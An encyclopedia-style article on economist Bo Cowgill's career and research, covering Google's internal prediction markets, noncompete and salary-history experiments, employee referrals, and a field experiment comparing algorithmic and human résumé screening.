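# The career and research of Bo Cowgill

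## Education, work at Google and academic posts

Bo Cowgill is an economist who studies how companies gather information and choose people, and when algorithms do this better than humans. He is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management and, for 2026–2027, a visiting scholar at the Russell Sage Foundation, a New York organisation that supports social science research. IZA, a network of labour economists to which he belongs, lists both posts, and the foundation's announcement of its 2026–27 visiting fellows lists him under Toronto. He joined Toronto recently. His curriculum vitae of 15 May 2026 still gave Columbia University as his employer, and Columbia Business School's directory listed him on the faculty in June. A paper he released in July gives his Toronto address.

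Much of his work falls under people analytics, the use of data to guide hiring, promotion and other decisions about employees. Some companies now delegate part of that work to algorithms. An algorithm that ranks job applicants learns from training data, such as old résumés and records of whom the company interviewed. If the recruiters favoured one group, the algorithm can learn to favour it too. This is one source of algorithmic bias, which is systematic error or unequal treatment of groups in an algorithm's decisions. Researchers measure it in several ways, which do not always agree. Human judgment is also inconsistent, and Cowgill told Allen (2020), in *2020 Best 40 Under 40 Professors*, that researchers had studied this flaw far less than bias. He ran an experiment on résumé screening to find out how an algorithm could use that inconsistency.

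That was a field experiment, the method he uses most outside his work with company records. Researchers randomly vary something in a real setting, such as the contract a firm offers, so that the groups they compare should differ in little else. Cowgill thinks corporate data science mostly falls short of this standard. He told Allen that companies were investing more in it, but "most of their applications are still correlational". The results of field experiments often circulate for years as working papers, studies that have not appeared in a journal and may never do so.

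### Stanford, Google and Berkeley

Cowgill received a bachelor's degree in public policy from Stanford in 2004. Allen writes that he joined Google after college, but Cowgill's CV dates his time there from 2003, a year before his degree, to 2016. The CV describes his work as engineering, product management and economic research for Hal Varian, Google's chief economist. The previous year's version (Cowgill 2025) places him on Google's economics research team. Varian had been founding dean of Berkeley's School of Information and had taught at its Haas School of Business, and he used his research on market design to refine Google's advertising platform. When Allen asked Cowgill when he knew he wanted to be a business school professor, he pointed to his years working under Varian.

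Cowgill was a full-time Google employee for only part of those thirteen years, from 2003 to 2009, according to a footnote in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), a study of betting markets inside companies. The longer span in his CV therefore includes his years as a doctoral student. The footnote also discloses that he had received financial support and research data from Google since 2009. This support for some of his early work bears on how one reads the research, as does the fact that he had helped to create, several years before he became an economist, the Google markets that he later analysed.

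One student Allen quotes calls Cowgill the economist who solved people-management problems at Google. Cowgill does not include data scientist or people analytics among the roles he lists there, but his CV does list people analytics under teaching, as the subject of a course he gave at Columbia.

While at Google, he also began a company-funded master's degree in statistics at Stanford, which he left unfinished in 2009. He then went to Haas, where he earned a master's degree in 2011 and a PhD in business and public policy in 2015. His adviser was John Morgan, an economic theorist who taught with classroom games. Part of his doctoral funding came through the Good Judgment Project, a team in a US government forecasting competition, so forecasting was a theme of his doctoral years as well as his time at Google.

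The dissertation won the Ronald H. Coase award in 2016. By then he had published the prediction-market study and a study of hiring through employee referrals in two of the most selective journals in economics. In 2014 he also published an article in *Management Science* on television advertising and online search, written with Mingyu Joo, Kenneth Wilbur and Yi Zhu. INFORMS, a society for operations research, gave it a prize for long-term impact nine years later.

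### Columbia

Cowgill worked at Columbia Business School from 2016 to 2026 and was a visiting assistant professor at the Wharton School in autumn 2024. At first he taught the core strategy course, along with research methods and strategy for doctoral students. In 2019 he started an elective called People Analytics and Strategy, which won an Ideas Worth Teaching award from the Aspen Institute that year. The course had units on algorithmic bias and on bans on asking applicants about past pay. His guests included Facebook's head of people analytics and, because the field borrows some of its ideas from sport, R. C. Buford of the San Antonio Spurs. In 2020 the business-school magazine *Poets&Quants* named him one of the 40 best business professors under 40, which prompted Allen's interview.

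He was also active in algorithmic fairness, a field built largely by computer scientists. He sat on the programme committee of a conference on AI, ethics and society in 2018, and organised a session on algorithmic fairness and bias at the American Economic Association's annual meeting in January 2020. At the main computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, he chaired two sessions in 2019 and was an area chair in 2022. He was one of twelve Columbia professors who proposed a $10 million centre for trustworthy AI to the National Science Foundation, with the hiring-software company Pymetrics, New York City's human rights commission and the American Civil Liberties Union as partners. He wrote his later essays with the economist Catherine Tucker and ran his experiments on generative AI during the same period.

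Most of his research at Columbia was about labour markets more broadly. He had advised several of his co-authors. Patryk Perkowski and Brandon Freiberg wrote their doctorates under him.

### Salary histories

Cowgill has worked with the economists Amanda Agan and Laura Gee to study the effects of job applicants volunteering their past salaries where employers are forbidden to ask. New York City and other places have banned employers from asking applicants what they earned in their last job, in the hope that workers underpaid by one employer will not be underpaid by the next as a result.

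Economists call the danger unravelling. Applicants with high salaries have a reason to disclose them. An employer who hears high salaries from some applicants may then suspect that the rest earned little, which gives the best paid of those still silent a reason to disclose too, and so on down the scale until silence protects hardly anybody. Agan, Cowgill and Gee surveyed workers about voluntary disclosure for a short article in 2020 and published a fuller study in *Organization Science* in 2024. The later paper's title states its finding that the bans unravel "when men volunteer their income". If men are more willing than women to disclose their salaries, the applicants who stay silent are disproportionately women, whom supporters of the bans most wanted to help.

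The three studied employers' reactions in a companion paper, which the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* published in 2024. They used what Cowgill calls a two-sided audit. In an ordinary audit study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ in one respect and compare the replies. A two-sided audit also includes the employer's side of the exchange in the experiment. The *Journal of Political Economy* rejected a further paper by the same team, on how to measure discrimination when the subjects know they are in an experiment, but invited them to submit a new version.

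### Noncompete clauses

A noncompete clause forbids a worker to join a competitor for some time after leaving. Its defenders say that workers can refuse the clause or ask for more money, and that firms need it to protect their secrets. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, tested both claims in a field experiment with two investment firms, which they call Firm A and Firm B. (Evan Starr, at the University of Maryland, has written widely on such clauses.)

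In the summer and autumn of 2023 Firm A offered work to about 14,000 freelance recruiters. The task was to read eight résumés for a real vacancy and pick out promising candidates, for at most an hour's pay. Chance set the wage at $25 or $60 an hour, and chance also decided which of three contracts a recruiter received:

- a contract with no noncompete;
- a contract with the clause on page seven of eight, where Firm A had normally put it;
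- a contract with the clause on page one, a mention of it in the first email and a separate signature to acknowledge it.

Every contract included a nondisclosure agreement. Firm B then asked the people Firm A had hired to help it find candidates for its own vacancy. A recruiter could do this by handing over Firm A's résumés, so the researchers could observe leaks directly, whereas earlier studies had relied on proxies such as patent citations. At the end, Firm A released some workers from the clause several months early, again at random.

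Few people seem to have noticed the noncompete clause on page seven. Half of those who opened the contract spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page, and the researchers detected no difference in acceptance between this contract and the one without a noncompete. When the clause was on page one, recruiters were 15 percent less likely to accept, about the effect of a $12 cut in the hourly wage. The higher wage did not make them more willing to accept a noncompete. This is only partial evidence against the idea that workers give up their freedom to change jobs in exchange for better pay, because the researchers set the wages themselves and firms elsewhere might still pay more for jobs with noncompetes.

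The researchers detected no effect of the noncompete on moves to Firm B until Firm A sent a closing message that reminded workers of their obligations. After that, people with a noncompete moved less, even in states whose courts do not enforce the clauses. Cowgill and colleagues put the difference at 36 percent for the prominent clause and 52 percent for the buried one, but they describe these figures in the abstract as the rise in mobility from removing the clause and in the introduction as the fall from having it. Those are different quantities (it takes a rise of 108 percent to undo a fall of 52 percent), so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. People whom Firm A released early from the clause were 20 percent more likely to apply to a competitor, which also suggests that the clause reduces mobility.

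Removing the clause raised workers' total earnings from the two firms by 12 percent if it had been buried and by 17 percent if it had been prominent. Workers with the buried clause lost money mostly by turning down Firm B later, while those with the prominent clause lost it by turning down Firm A at the start. Data from a payroll platform showed little sign that workers made up the difference with other clients.

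The researchers found no increase in leaks of secrets when they dropped the noncompete, and could rule out even small effects. Every contract kept the nondisclosure agreement, so they were comparing one legal protection with two. The secrets were a firm's candidates and its recruiting practices, and the result might be different for other kinds of secrets, such as a trading strategy.

A small model in the paper shows how someone can sign freely and still end up worse off. Worker *i* accepts the job if

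$$w + d_i - \hat{p}_n \hat{p}_e k \ge 0.$$

Here *w* is the wage, *d* is a negative number for how much the worker dislikes the job, and *k* is the loss from a blocked move. The two probabilities are the worker's guesses that the contract contains a noncompete and that the firm or the law will make it effective. What the worker finally gets depends on the facts, so each probability becomes zero or one. If the loss is 100 and both guesses are one half, the worker allows for a loss of 25 at signing but loses 100 if the clause is there and is effective. If a rule makes employers display the clause, workers will know whether it is there but not whether it will be effective, so some will still regret signing.

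In the experiment, recruiters who had signed the prominent clause were later more willing to work for the competitor than those who had signed the buried one, which may further complicate disclosure rules. Cowgill and colleagues suspect that a visible clause deters cautious people and leaves those who do not expect to get caught.

It is debatable how far these findings apply to ordinary employment. The workers were freelancers with an hour of paid work, and the researchers had required that nobody enforce Firm A's noncompetes and nondisclosure agreements. An employee with a career at stake might read page seven more closely. But recruiters know employment contracts better than most workers do, and they depend on having several clients. They also did not treat the job as a one-off, since 97 percent of those who finished it kept the contract open.

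A conference on field experiments gave the study its prize for the most creative paper in 2025. As of May 2026, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* had rejected the paper and invited a new submission, and the July 2026 version is a working paper. Cowgill will continue to study the subject in New York. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Bo Cowgill*, he plans to track workers' outcomes over a longer period and to test whether noncompetes change how much employers invest in training. Defenders of noncompetes have long claimed that the clauses encourage this investment.

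### Talent markets and lobbying

Cowgill, Perkowski, Jonathan Davis and Pablo Montagnes have studied how large companies move people between jobs internally. Managers and workers have preferences about each other, so the problem resembles assigning pupils to schools or young doctors to hospitals. Economists who design such systems often aim for a stable match, in which no worker and manager would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. In a 2024 *Management Science* article, the four examined what happens when a company applies this idea to its own staff. They also wrote a guide for managers in the *Harvard Business Review*, and the *Strategic Management Journal* has asked them to revise a second paper, on how internal talent markets relate to a firm's strategy.

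Cowgill's work on corporate political power examines a possible effect of mergers that competition authorities seldom weigh, which is that a larger company may gain more influence over the rules as well as more of the market. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) compared companies' political activity before and after mergers, then checked the result with a second method based on differences in companies' exposure to mergers. Both methods showed large and lasting increases in lobbying after a merger, by the companies themselves and by their trade associations. Some companies set up their first in-house lobbying team. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker. Because mergers don't happen at random, the causal claim rests on more assumptions than in the noncompete experiment, although the agreement between the two methods supports it. The *American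 Economic Journal: Economic Policy* conditionally accepted the paper in 2026.

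## Company records on prediction markets and employee referrals

Before he turned to field experiments, Cowgill worked mostly with records that companies kept for their own purposes. The first records came from a prediction market he had helped build at Google, in which employees bet on events at the company.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. Suppose a contract pays 1 if a product launches on time and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an on-time launch is 80 percent likely will expect to gain by buying at 0.70, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks it is less than 70 percent likely will expect to gain by selling, which pushes the price down. The price therefore moves towards roughly an average of the traders' opinions, weighted by how much they are willing to bet, and people can read it as a probability.

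Researchers often score such forecasts by squared error, so lower scores are better. If the price is 0.70 and the launch happens, the error is 0.30 and the score is 0.09. An expert who said 0.50 would score 0.25. If the launch fails, the market scores 0.49 and the expert still scores 0.25. Because a single event proves little, researchers average over many. If launches priced at 0.70 happen 70 percent of the time, the market's average score is 0.21, only 16 percent better than the score of an expert who always says 0.50. A modest percentage gain can therefore reflect a good deal of information.

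### Google's market

The market opened in April 2005. In *Putting crowd wisdom to work*, Cowgill (2005) named four other employees as founders (Doug Banks, Patri Friedman, Ilya Kirnos and Piaw Na) and said Varian gave some help. Within six months, more than a thousand people had traded on 146 events. Cowgill reported that events happened about as often as their prices implied, and that prices became more decisive as the deadline approached.

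Any Google employee could trade. Many of the markets asked whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time or reaching a certain number of Gmail users, and they covered over 60 percent of the company-wide goals. When the answer was a number, an expert such as the product manager divided the possible answers into five ranges that seemed equally likely, each with its own contract. About a third of the markets were for fun, on subjects like the quality of a *Star Wars* film. Trading in the fun markets rose and fell with trading in the serious ones, so the fun markets may have attracted people to the serious ones more than they distracted from them.

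Traders used an artificial currency, the Gooble, and everyone started each quarter with the same amount. At the end of the quarter, Google converted Goobles into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. Google used a raffle because each extra Gooble then added the same chance of winning. A single prize for the richest trader would have distorted prices by encouraging people to gamble on unlikely events.

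### Optimism and office neighbours

In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (2008), Cowgill, Justin Wolfers (then at Wharton) and Eric Zitzewitz (then at Dartmouth) studied the first two and a half years of Google's prediction markets, in which 1,463 people made 70,706 trades across 270 markets. Traders were more likely than Google's staff as a whole to be programmers and to subscribe to email lists about investing or poker. One employee wrote a trading robot that took part in about half of all trades, but the findings about which traders caused the biases did not depend on it.

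Prices were reasonably accurate, but on average they overstated the chances of outcomes that were good for Google by about 10 percentage points. In markets with two possible outcomes, the better one for Google traded at 0.46 and paid about 0.20 on average. This optimism was confined to things that employees could control, such as finishing projects and opening offices, and did not extend to demand for Google's products. Bad luck seems unlikely to explain the gap, because Google's share price more than tripled over the period.

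Newly hired employees, most of whom had come straight from university, were more optimistic than their colleagues. Cowgill and Zitzewitz later suggested that the new hires may have mistaken goals for forecasts. Google advised its teams to set targets that they would meet only 65 percent of the time.

The bias also rose with Google's share price. It was 4.4 points larger after a day when the shares rose by 2 percent, and the effect disappeared a day later. Good news about the company should have had a more lasting effect, so mood is the likelier explanation. Cowgill told Bloomberg (2008) that employees might also work differently on such days, or score job candidates differently. He and Zitzewitz found in a separate working paper on "mood swings" that job satisfaction, hours worked and the evaluation of candidates all changed from day to day with the company's share price.

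The researchers also knew where employees sat. An employee was 12 to 20 percent more likely to bet on an outcome if a colleague ten feet away had bet on it. The correlation weakened with distance, and people on different floors of one building traded no more alike than people in different cities. A five-foot wall between desks made no difference. People who asked each other for professional advice also traded alike, as did those who shared a native language other than English, but friendship was a weak predictor of similar trading.

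Google moved its American employees to new desks about every 90 days, which made it possible to check whether neighbours traded alike simply because like-minded people sat together. People's trades resembled those of their current neighbours and of their neighbours three months earlier, but not those of people who would sit near them three months later. This is good evidence that sitting together made people trade alike, though it doesn't show what passed between them.

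Neighbours who trade alike may be sharing knowledge or copying each other's mistakes, and a market gains little from ten people who all repeat one opinion. ITBusiness.ca's *Google searches for way to improve business decisions* therefore went too far in reporting that the result confirmed the wisdom of seating employees close together. Cowgill and colleagues warned that many of the questions had little to do with traders' main jobs, so the findings might not apply to the information people need for their work.

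### Google, Ford and "Firm X"

Cowgill and Zitzewitz then added two more companies, in the paper that appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2015. The published version calls the third company Firm X. A draft from September 2013 identifies it as Koch Industries, a maker of fuels, chemicals and other basic materials, and gives these details:

| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
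| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and vehicle design | 58 hand-picked employees |
| Main subjects | Company goals and outside news | Weekly car sales and new features | The economy, commodity prices and politics |
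| Reward | Raffle | Lottery for $100 gift certificates | Recognition |
| Squared error compared with experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8% to 9% lower |

The markets made more accurate forecasts than the experts at all three firms, even though the companies let few people trade and offered small prizes, and some traders had reasons to make their own projects look good.

The comparison at Ford is the most demanding, because Ford employed professionals to forecast weekly sales and used their figures to plan production. The market's squared error was 26 percent lower than the expert's, which makes its typical miss only about 14 percent smaller. The comparison covers just six vehicle models over 13 weeks, so a difference this large would turn up about one time in ten even if the two were equally good. When the researchers combined the two forecasts to predict actual sales, the market forecast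 got a weight of 0.67 and the expert forecast 0.38, so Ford would probably have done best to use both.

At Google and Koch, the differences are much less likely to be due to chance, but the expert forecasts were a weaker benchmark. Most of the experts had only been asked to choose sensible ranges or thresholds for the contracts, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz inferred their forecasts from these afterwards. Traders could see the ranges before they bet, so they started with the expert's opinion and could add their own.

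To look for biases, the researchers asked whether anything known at the time of a trade could predict its profit. In an efficient market it could not, because the price would already be the best available forecast:

$$P_t = E(Y \mid H_t).$$

Here *P* is the price at time *t*, *Y* is what the contract eventually pays, and *H* is everything publicly known at that time. Google's prices failed this test in several ways. Besides being optimistic, traders preferred buying to selling and overpriced the favourites. Koch's markets showed almost no bias.

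Ford's sales markets were fairly accurate, but in its markets on whether proposed car features would appeal to focus groups, traders badly overrated features that had only lukewarm support among employees. The 2013 draft describes this as optimism, but the abstract of the published version mentions an optimism bias only at Google. At Ford, betting on a good result always meant buying, so the data cannot distinguish optimism from a preference for buying.

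The biases at Google and in Ford's sales markets had largely disappeared by the end of the records. Experienced traders bet against them and made money, while people who had lost money were less likely to trade again. At Google, members of a project's team and their friends made about 10 percent of the trades and leaned towards optimism, perhaps from overconfidence or to impress their managers. Programmers and people at the main offices tended to take the other side. This is how a market is supposed to correct itself, but nobody assigned people to gain experience or to quit, and Google changed a great deal in those years, so the improvement may have had other causes. Ford's feature markets can't be used to test for improvement because Ford changed the rules after about two weeks.

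### Did managers decide better?

Trading records contain prices and outcomes, so researchers can use them to check whether a forecast was accurate, but not to learn what a manager would have done without it. When the first Google study came out, a commenter on Andrew Gelman's blog asked what value Google was getting from its markets apart from looking cool. The commenter was apparently the economist Robin Hanson, who had long advocated prediction markets.

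Cowgill and Zitzewitz replied with an anecdote about Google, which had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive. Traders bet heavily that it would fail again. At a company-wide meeting, a senior executive joked, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company," and then announced changes to the search. Google made the hire that quarter. Ford said in 2011 that it had dropped a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner because of trading in its feature markets.

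Readers of a later article raised a problem on Hacker News with judging markets like Google's by their accuracy. If a pessimistic forecast leads managers to prevent the predicted outcome, the traders who bet on it lose. A market that is useful in this way will look less accurate in the records, and informed traders may learn to avoid such questions.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to measure how prediction markets affected projects at Google by randomly choosing which goals got a market and comparing the outcomes. They calculated that Google had too few goals for the experiment to detect an effect unless it was implausibly large. Most companies have even fewer suitable goals.

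They also knew of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. The managers may have already known about the trouble and wanted to keep it from the rest of the staff, or they may not have wanted anyone to measure a project's prospects so clearly. Markets also raised a legal concern, because a market that reveals that a big project will fail creates inside information. Google therefore ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. The two economists concluded that companies could expect decent forecasts, but that it was harder to know whether managers would welcome the consequences.

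### Google's markets after Cowgill

Accounts differ on when and why the first market, called Prophit, ended. Schwarz and Taylor (2021), in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud*, date it from 2005 to 2007, the years Cowgill's data cover. Schwarz (2024), in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* in *Asterisk* magazine, says it was abandoned in 2011 and that gambling law blocked a public version. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the founders left and nobody really knew what to do with the market.

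Dan Schwarz, then a Google engineer, started a second market, called Gleangen, in 2020. By late 2021 it had collected over 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 employees. Anyone could propose a question, and moderators edited the wording. Traders won play money and a place on a leaderboard, and successful traders could place larger bets. Schwarz and Taylor judged the market fairly accurate on its first 200 questions about probabilities.

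Google employees told Astral Codex Ten that they saw no evidence of executives paying the market much attention. Its most popular use was to guess when people would have to return to the office. Schwarz came to think that the market had focused on the wrong questions. Employees forecast when Google would add a language model to Gmail, but executives would rather have known when Microsoft would add one to Outlook. Forecasts about competitors also avoid most of the office politics of forecasting a colleague's project.

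In a second essay, *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), Schwarz examined the large public markets Kalshi and Polymarket. He found that more trading went with greater accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, but found no significant relationship in shorter ones. The result for shorter markets fits Cowgill's evidence from Koch, where 57 frequent traders produced the best-calibrated prices of the three companies. Schwarz also noted that Metaculus, a forecasting website where he used to work, had published accurate forecasts for over ten years with little effect on institutions. A lack of accuracy therefore does not seem to be the main obstacle to institutions using forecasts.

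One proposed remedy is a decision market, in which people bet on what will happen if a company makes a particular choice. The organisers usually cancel the bets if the company doesn't make that choice. Cowgill has an unfinished project with Zikai Xu called "Decision Markets".

### Employee referrals

Cowgill also used company records in his other major paper of 2015, *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals*, written with Stephen Burks, Mitchell Hoffman and Michael Housman for the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. They used personnel data from nine large firms in three industries (call centres, trucking and high technology) to find out what firms gain from the common practice of encouraging employees to recommend people they know.

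The company records covered people from application to departure. Referred applicants were more likely to get an offer and more likely to accept it, although their measured skills were similar to those of other applicants. Once hired, they were about as productive as other workers on most measures, but referred truckers had fewer accidents and referred high-tech workers produced more patents. The clearest difference was that referred workers were substantially less likely to quit, and they also earned slightly more.

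In call centres and trucking, where the researchers could estimate the profit from each worker, referred workers were substantially more profitable. Most of the advantage came from lower turnover and cheaper recruitment. If a firm spends $1,200 on recruiting and training each worker, the cost is $200 a month for someone who stays six months and $100 a month for someone who stays a year, even if the work is no better.

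The reason referred workers stay is harder to establish. Employees may know which of their friends would like the job, and tell them honestly what it involves. Or referred workers may stay because they enjoy working with a friend, in which case the benefit doesn't come from better selection. Recruiters may also treat referred applicants differently, which would create differences between referred and other hires that don't appear in the records.

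If employees currently recommend only people they are sure about, a large referral bonus might bring in weaker candidates and erase the advantage of hiring through referrals. The company records cover referrals that employees chose to make, so predicting the effect of a new policy would take something closer to random assignment.

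## A field experiment on screening résumés by machine

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) used random assignment to test whether an algorithm could choose better applicants to interview than the experienced recruiters at a large company. The paper also contains a model of when an algorithm that learns from biased decisions will correct the bias and when it will make it worse. The work predates generative AI, and the algorithm counted words on résumés and gave them weights.

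### When noise corrects bias

In the model, a recruiter chooses one of two applicants to interview and earns a bonus if that person passes. One applicant is of a type that is more likely to pass, but the recruiter is biased towards the other. The recruiter is also noisy, because passing influences that have nothing to do with the applicants affect each decision. Cowgill's examples include the weather, sports results and the share-price moods he had studied with Zitzewitz. The recruiter picks the better applicant if

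$$r p_1 + \eta > r p_0 + b.$$

Here *r* is the bonus, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the pass rates of the better and the weaker type, *b* is the strength of the bias, and *η* is the noise, which averages zero. Cowgill calls the probability that this happens *q*. If the bias outweighs the bonus and there is no noise, *q* is zero. Noise raises *q* towards one half.

An engineer then trains an algorithm on the recruiter's past cases. The training data record each applicant's type and whether the company made an offer, but not who had an interview, so someone the recruiter passed over looks the same as someone who failed. The algorithm always picks the type that received more offers. It therefore picks the better type only if

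$$q p_1 > (1-q)\,p_0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q > \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1}.$$

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) contains the proof. Suppose the recruiter has chosen between 1,000 pairs of applicants, and the two types pass interviews at rates of 0.6 and 0.4. Let *q* be the share of pairs in which the recruiter chose the better type. The threshold for *q* is then 0.40. If *q* was 0.45, the recruiter interviewed 450 of the better type, of whom 270 passed, and 550 of the weaker type, of whom 220 passed. The better type received more offers despite the bias, so the algorithm always picks it, and the success rate rises from 0.49 to 0.60. The table shows three other cases.

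| *q* | Offers to the better type | Offers to the weaker type | Recruiter's success rate | Algorithm always picks | Algorithm's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bias, no noise) | 0 | 400 | 0.40 | Weaker type | 0.40 |
| 0.30 (bias, some noise) | 180 | 280 | 0.46 | Weaker type | 0.40 |
| 0.45 (bias, more noise) | 270 | 220 | 0.49 | Better type | 0.60 |
| 0.80 (noise, no bias) | 480 | 80 | 0.56 | Better type | 0.60 |

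Some noise is necessary because if a recruiter never picks the better type of applicant, there is no record of how well that type does, and the algorithm can only copy the recruiter's bias. With a little noise, such as 0.30, the algorithm does worse than the recruiter, because the recruiter interviews some of the better applicants by accident and the algorithm, being perfectly consistent, interviews none. With more noise, these accidental interviews work like a small randomised trial in the company's records.

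The threshold comes from treating people who never had an interview as failures. If the records showed who was interviewed, the engineer could compare pass rates among only those people, 60 percent against 40, and in this model a modest number of accidental interviews would reveal the better type. So the model describes a naive way of building an algorithm, although Cowgill says it is common in practice. The noise in the recruiter's choices also has to be random. If the recruiter makes exceptions for people who are impressive in ways the data don't capture, those people are not typical of their type, and the algorithm will overrate others of that type.

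Some bias remains even above the threshold. At 0.45, the training data make the better type look about 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the weaker type, when the true ratio is 1.5. This does no harm if the algorithm only has to choose between the two types, but a real algorithm also considers factors such as grades and experience, and it would give the better type's advantage too little weight relative to them.

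Cowgill is too optimistic when he writes that the larger the bias, the less noise an algorithm needs to correct it. His algebra supports this only if a large bias means one that hides a large difference in ability. With pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the recruiter needs to pick the better type only slightly more than 10 percent of the time. But a stronger preference for the weaker type lowers *q*, and it then takes more noise to raise it above the threshold. A little inconsistency may therefore not be enough to correct the data of a company with deeply prejudiced recruiters.

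Biased interviewers are a further problem. If they fail a fifth of the better applicants who deserve to pass, the 270 offers in the example become 216, fewer than the weaker type's 220, and the algorithm switches to the weaker type. If they fail more than a third of those applicants, even recruiters who choose at random won't produce data good enough to correct the bias.

The model also implies that engineers who look for a close fit to historical data will tend to avoid the cases where an algorithm could do the most good. An algorithm can fit the data perfectly by copying a consistent, biased recruiter, but to correct bias it must often disagree with past decisions. Expert decisions may also make poor training data if experts are more consistent than other people but no less biased.

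### Weights and effects

Campaigners for transparency often want companies to publish the weights in their algorithms. Cowgill argues that weights do not show whom an algorithm helps, because that depends on what it replaces. Suppose an algorithm deducts 10 points from applicants without work experience, and anyone with at least 60 points gets an interview. An inexperienced applicant whose score falls from 75 to 65 still gets one. If recruiters used to reject everyone without experience, the algorithm helps this applicant despite the negative weight.

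In the model, the weight on the better type is the difference between the two shares that get offers, and the effect is the change in that type's chance of selection. At *q* = 0.45, the weight is +0.05 and the effect is +0.55. At *q* = 0.30, they are −0.10 and −0.30. In both cases the weight and effect differ in size but not in sign, although Cowgill presents them as proof that the signs can differ. With two types the signs always agree, because the algorithm picks whichever type has the higher score. Opposite signs require a more complex setting, like the example with points. Cowgill writes in the 2020 draft that weights and effects often had opposite signs in his experiment, but the section meant to present this evidence has only a heading.

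### The experiment

The company, a multinational conglomerate, was hiring software engineers at one of its locations. It had trained the algorithm on four years of applications for the job, several hundred thousand in all. The algorithm used applicants' education, past employers and job titles, the skills they listed, and how often they used particular words, such as "served" or "directed". It generally had no access to names or demographic data. As in the model, the programmers counted an application as a success if it had led to an offer, and ignored the difference between failing an interview and never having one. Recruiters could see everything the algorithm used and also look up an unfamiliar university.

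Over about a year, the algorithm scored some 40,000 applicants and approved the roughly 800 it gave at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. The company chose this cut-off partly because it could handle only so many extra interviews. Half of the 800, picked at random, were guaranteed an interview. Recruiters reviewed the other half as usual, along with everyone the algorithm had rejected. The interviewers did not know about the experiment, and the company's database made it look as if a recruiter had chosen the people with guaranteed interviews.

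Recruiters and the algorithm often agreed, so comparing the two halves directly would understate the difference between the methods. About 50 percent of the applicants without a guarantee got an interview anyway, against 80 percent of those with one. (The other 20 percent in each half withdrew, usually because they had taken another job.) The gap of 30 percentage points consists of marginal candidates, whom the algorithm approved and the recruiters would have rejected, most often for lack of qualifications. Cowgill estimated their pass rate by dividing the extra passes by the extra interviews:

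$$\text{pass rate of marginal candidates} = \frac{\text{passes with guarantee} - \text{passes without}}{\text{interviews with guarantee} - \text{interviews without}}.$$

If each half had 400 people, the half with the guarantee would have about 320 interviews and the other half 200, a difference of 120. Forty-four extra passes would then give a pass rate of 37 percent for the extra interviews, the figure Cowgill reports. The method works because only chance decided who got the guarantee, and the guarantee did not take an interview from anyone else. The company also made an offer to everyone who passed, so one person's passing did not take a job from another.

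Cowgill reports that marginal candidates were 14 percent more likely to pass and get an offer than people whom both the algorithm and the recruiters approved. They were also 18 percent more likely to accept an offer and 12 percent less likely to show signs of a competing offer when negotiating pay. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. On a bell curve, a gain of that size would move an average worker to between the 58th and 66th percentiles.

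The productivity measure was the number of lines of code a person added or deleted per day. This is crude, since a good programmer may solve a problem with fewer lines, but colleagues reviewed every contribution, and the company did not reward volume.

According to Cowgill, the gains came from non-traditional candidates, such as graduates of less prestigious universities and people without work experience or a referral. He also reports that the algorithm increased the hiring of women and racial minorities.

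Interviewers rated the algorithm's candidates no higher than the recruiters' candidates for general aptitude, but higher for leadership and cultural fit, which people often assume humans judge better than machines. The company introduced these ratings gradually, so Cowgill had them for only some candidates. He therefore supplemented the experiment by comparing applicants just above and just below the 10 percent cut-off.

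Recruiters were looking at the right information but giving it the wrong weight. The algorithm's advantage did not come from obscure clues that a human would miss, since a simple formula with a few variables could reproduce 70 to 90 percent of the benefit. Cowgill thinks the company might still have needed the complicated model to discover the right weights.

He also looked at what happened when recruiters learned the algorithm's recommendations. Excluding applicants who had withdrawn, recruiters judging independently agreed with 60 percent of its choices. When told that the algorithm had recommended someone, they agreed 85 percent of the time. Their ratings helped to predict who would pass, but did not improve the prediction once Cowgill took the algorithm's score into account. This is weak evidence that recruiters have nothing to contribute, because they already knew that the algorithm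 had approved the applicant when they gave their ratings.

### Strength of the evidence

The random guarantee is a strong design, and few companies have allowed anything like it. The 2020 draft of the paper, however, is unfinished. It has "X%" in place of the figure for how far marginal candidates outperformed the comparison groups in interviews, and "TODO" in place of the number of applicants the recruiters selected. The tables are missing, so readers cannot check the margins of error. The abstract gives the increase in offer acceptance as 18 percent, but the results section gives an acceptance rate of 87 percent and describes it as about 15 percent above the control group's average. Different comparison groups might explain the gap, but Cowgill does not say so.

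The draft is also inconsistent about what the recruiters knew. They were unaware of the algorithm according to the description of the design, but some were told its recommendations according to the results. If those recruiters also judged applicants in the control group, what they learned could have influenced their decisions there.

A pass rate of 37 percent and an acceptance rate of 87 percent imply fewer than 40 extra hires, so the productivity estimate is based on a few dozen people. The claim about non-traditional candidates has even less visible support, because the section on differences between groups also has a heading but no text.

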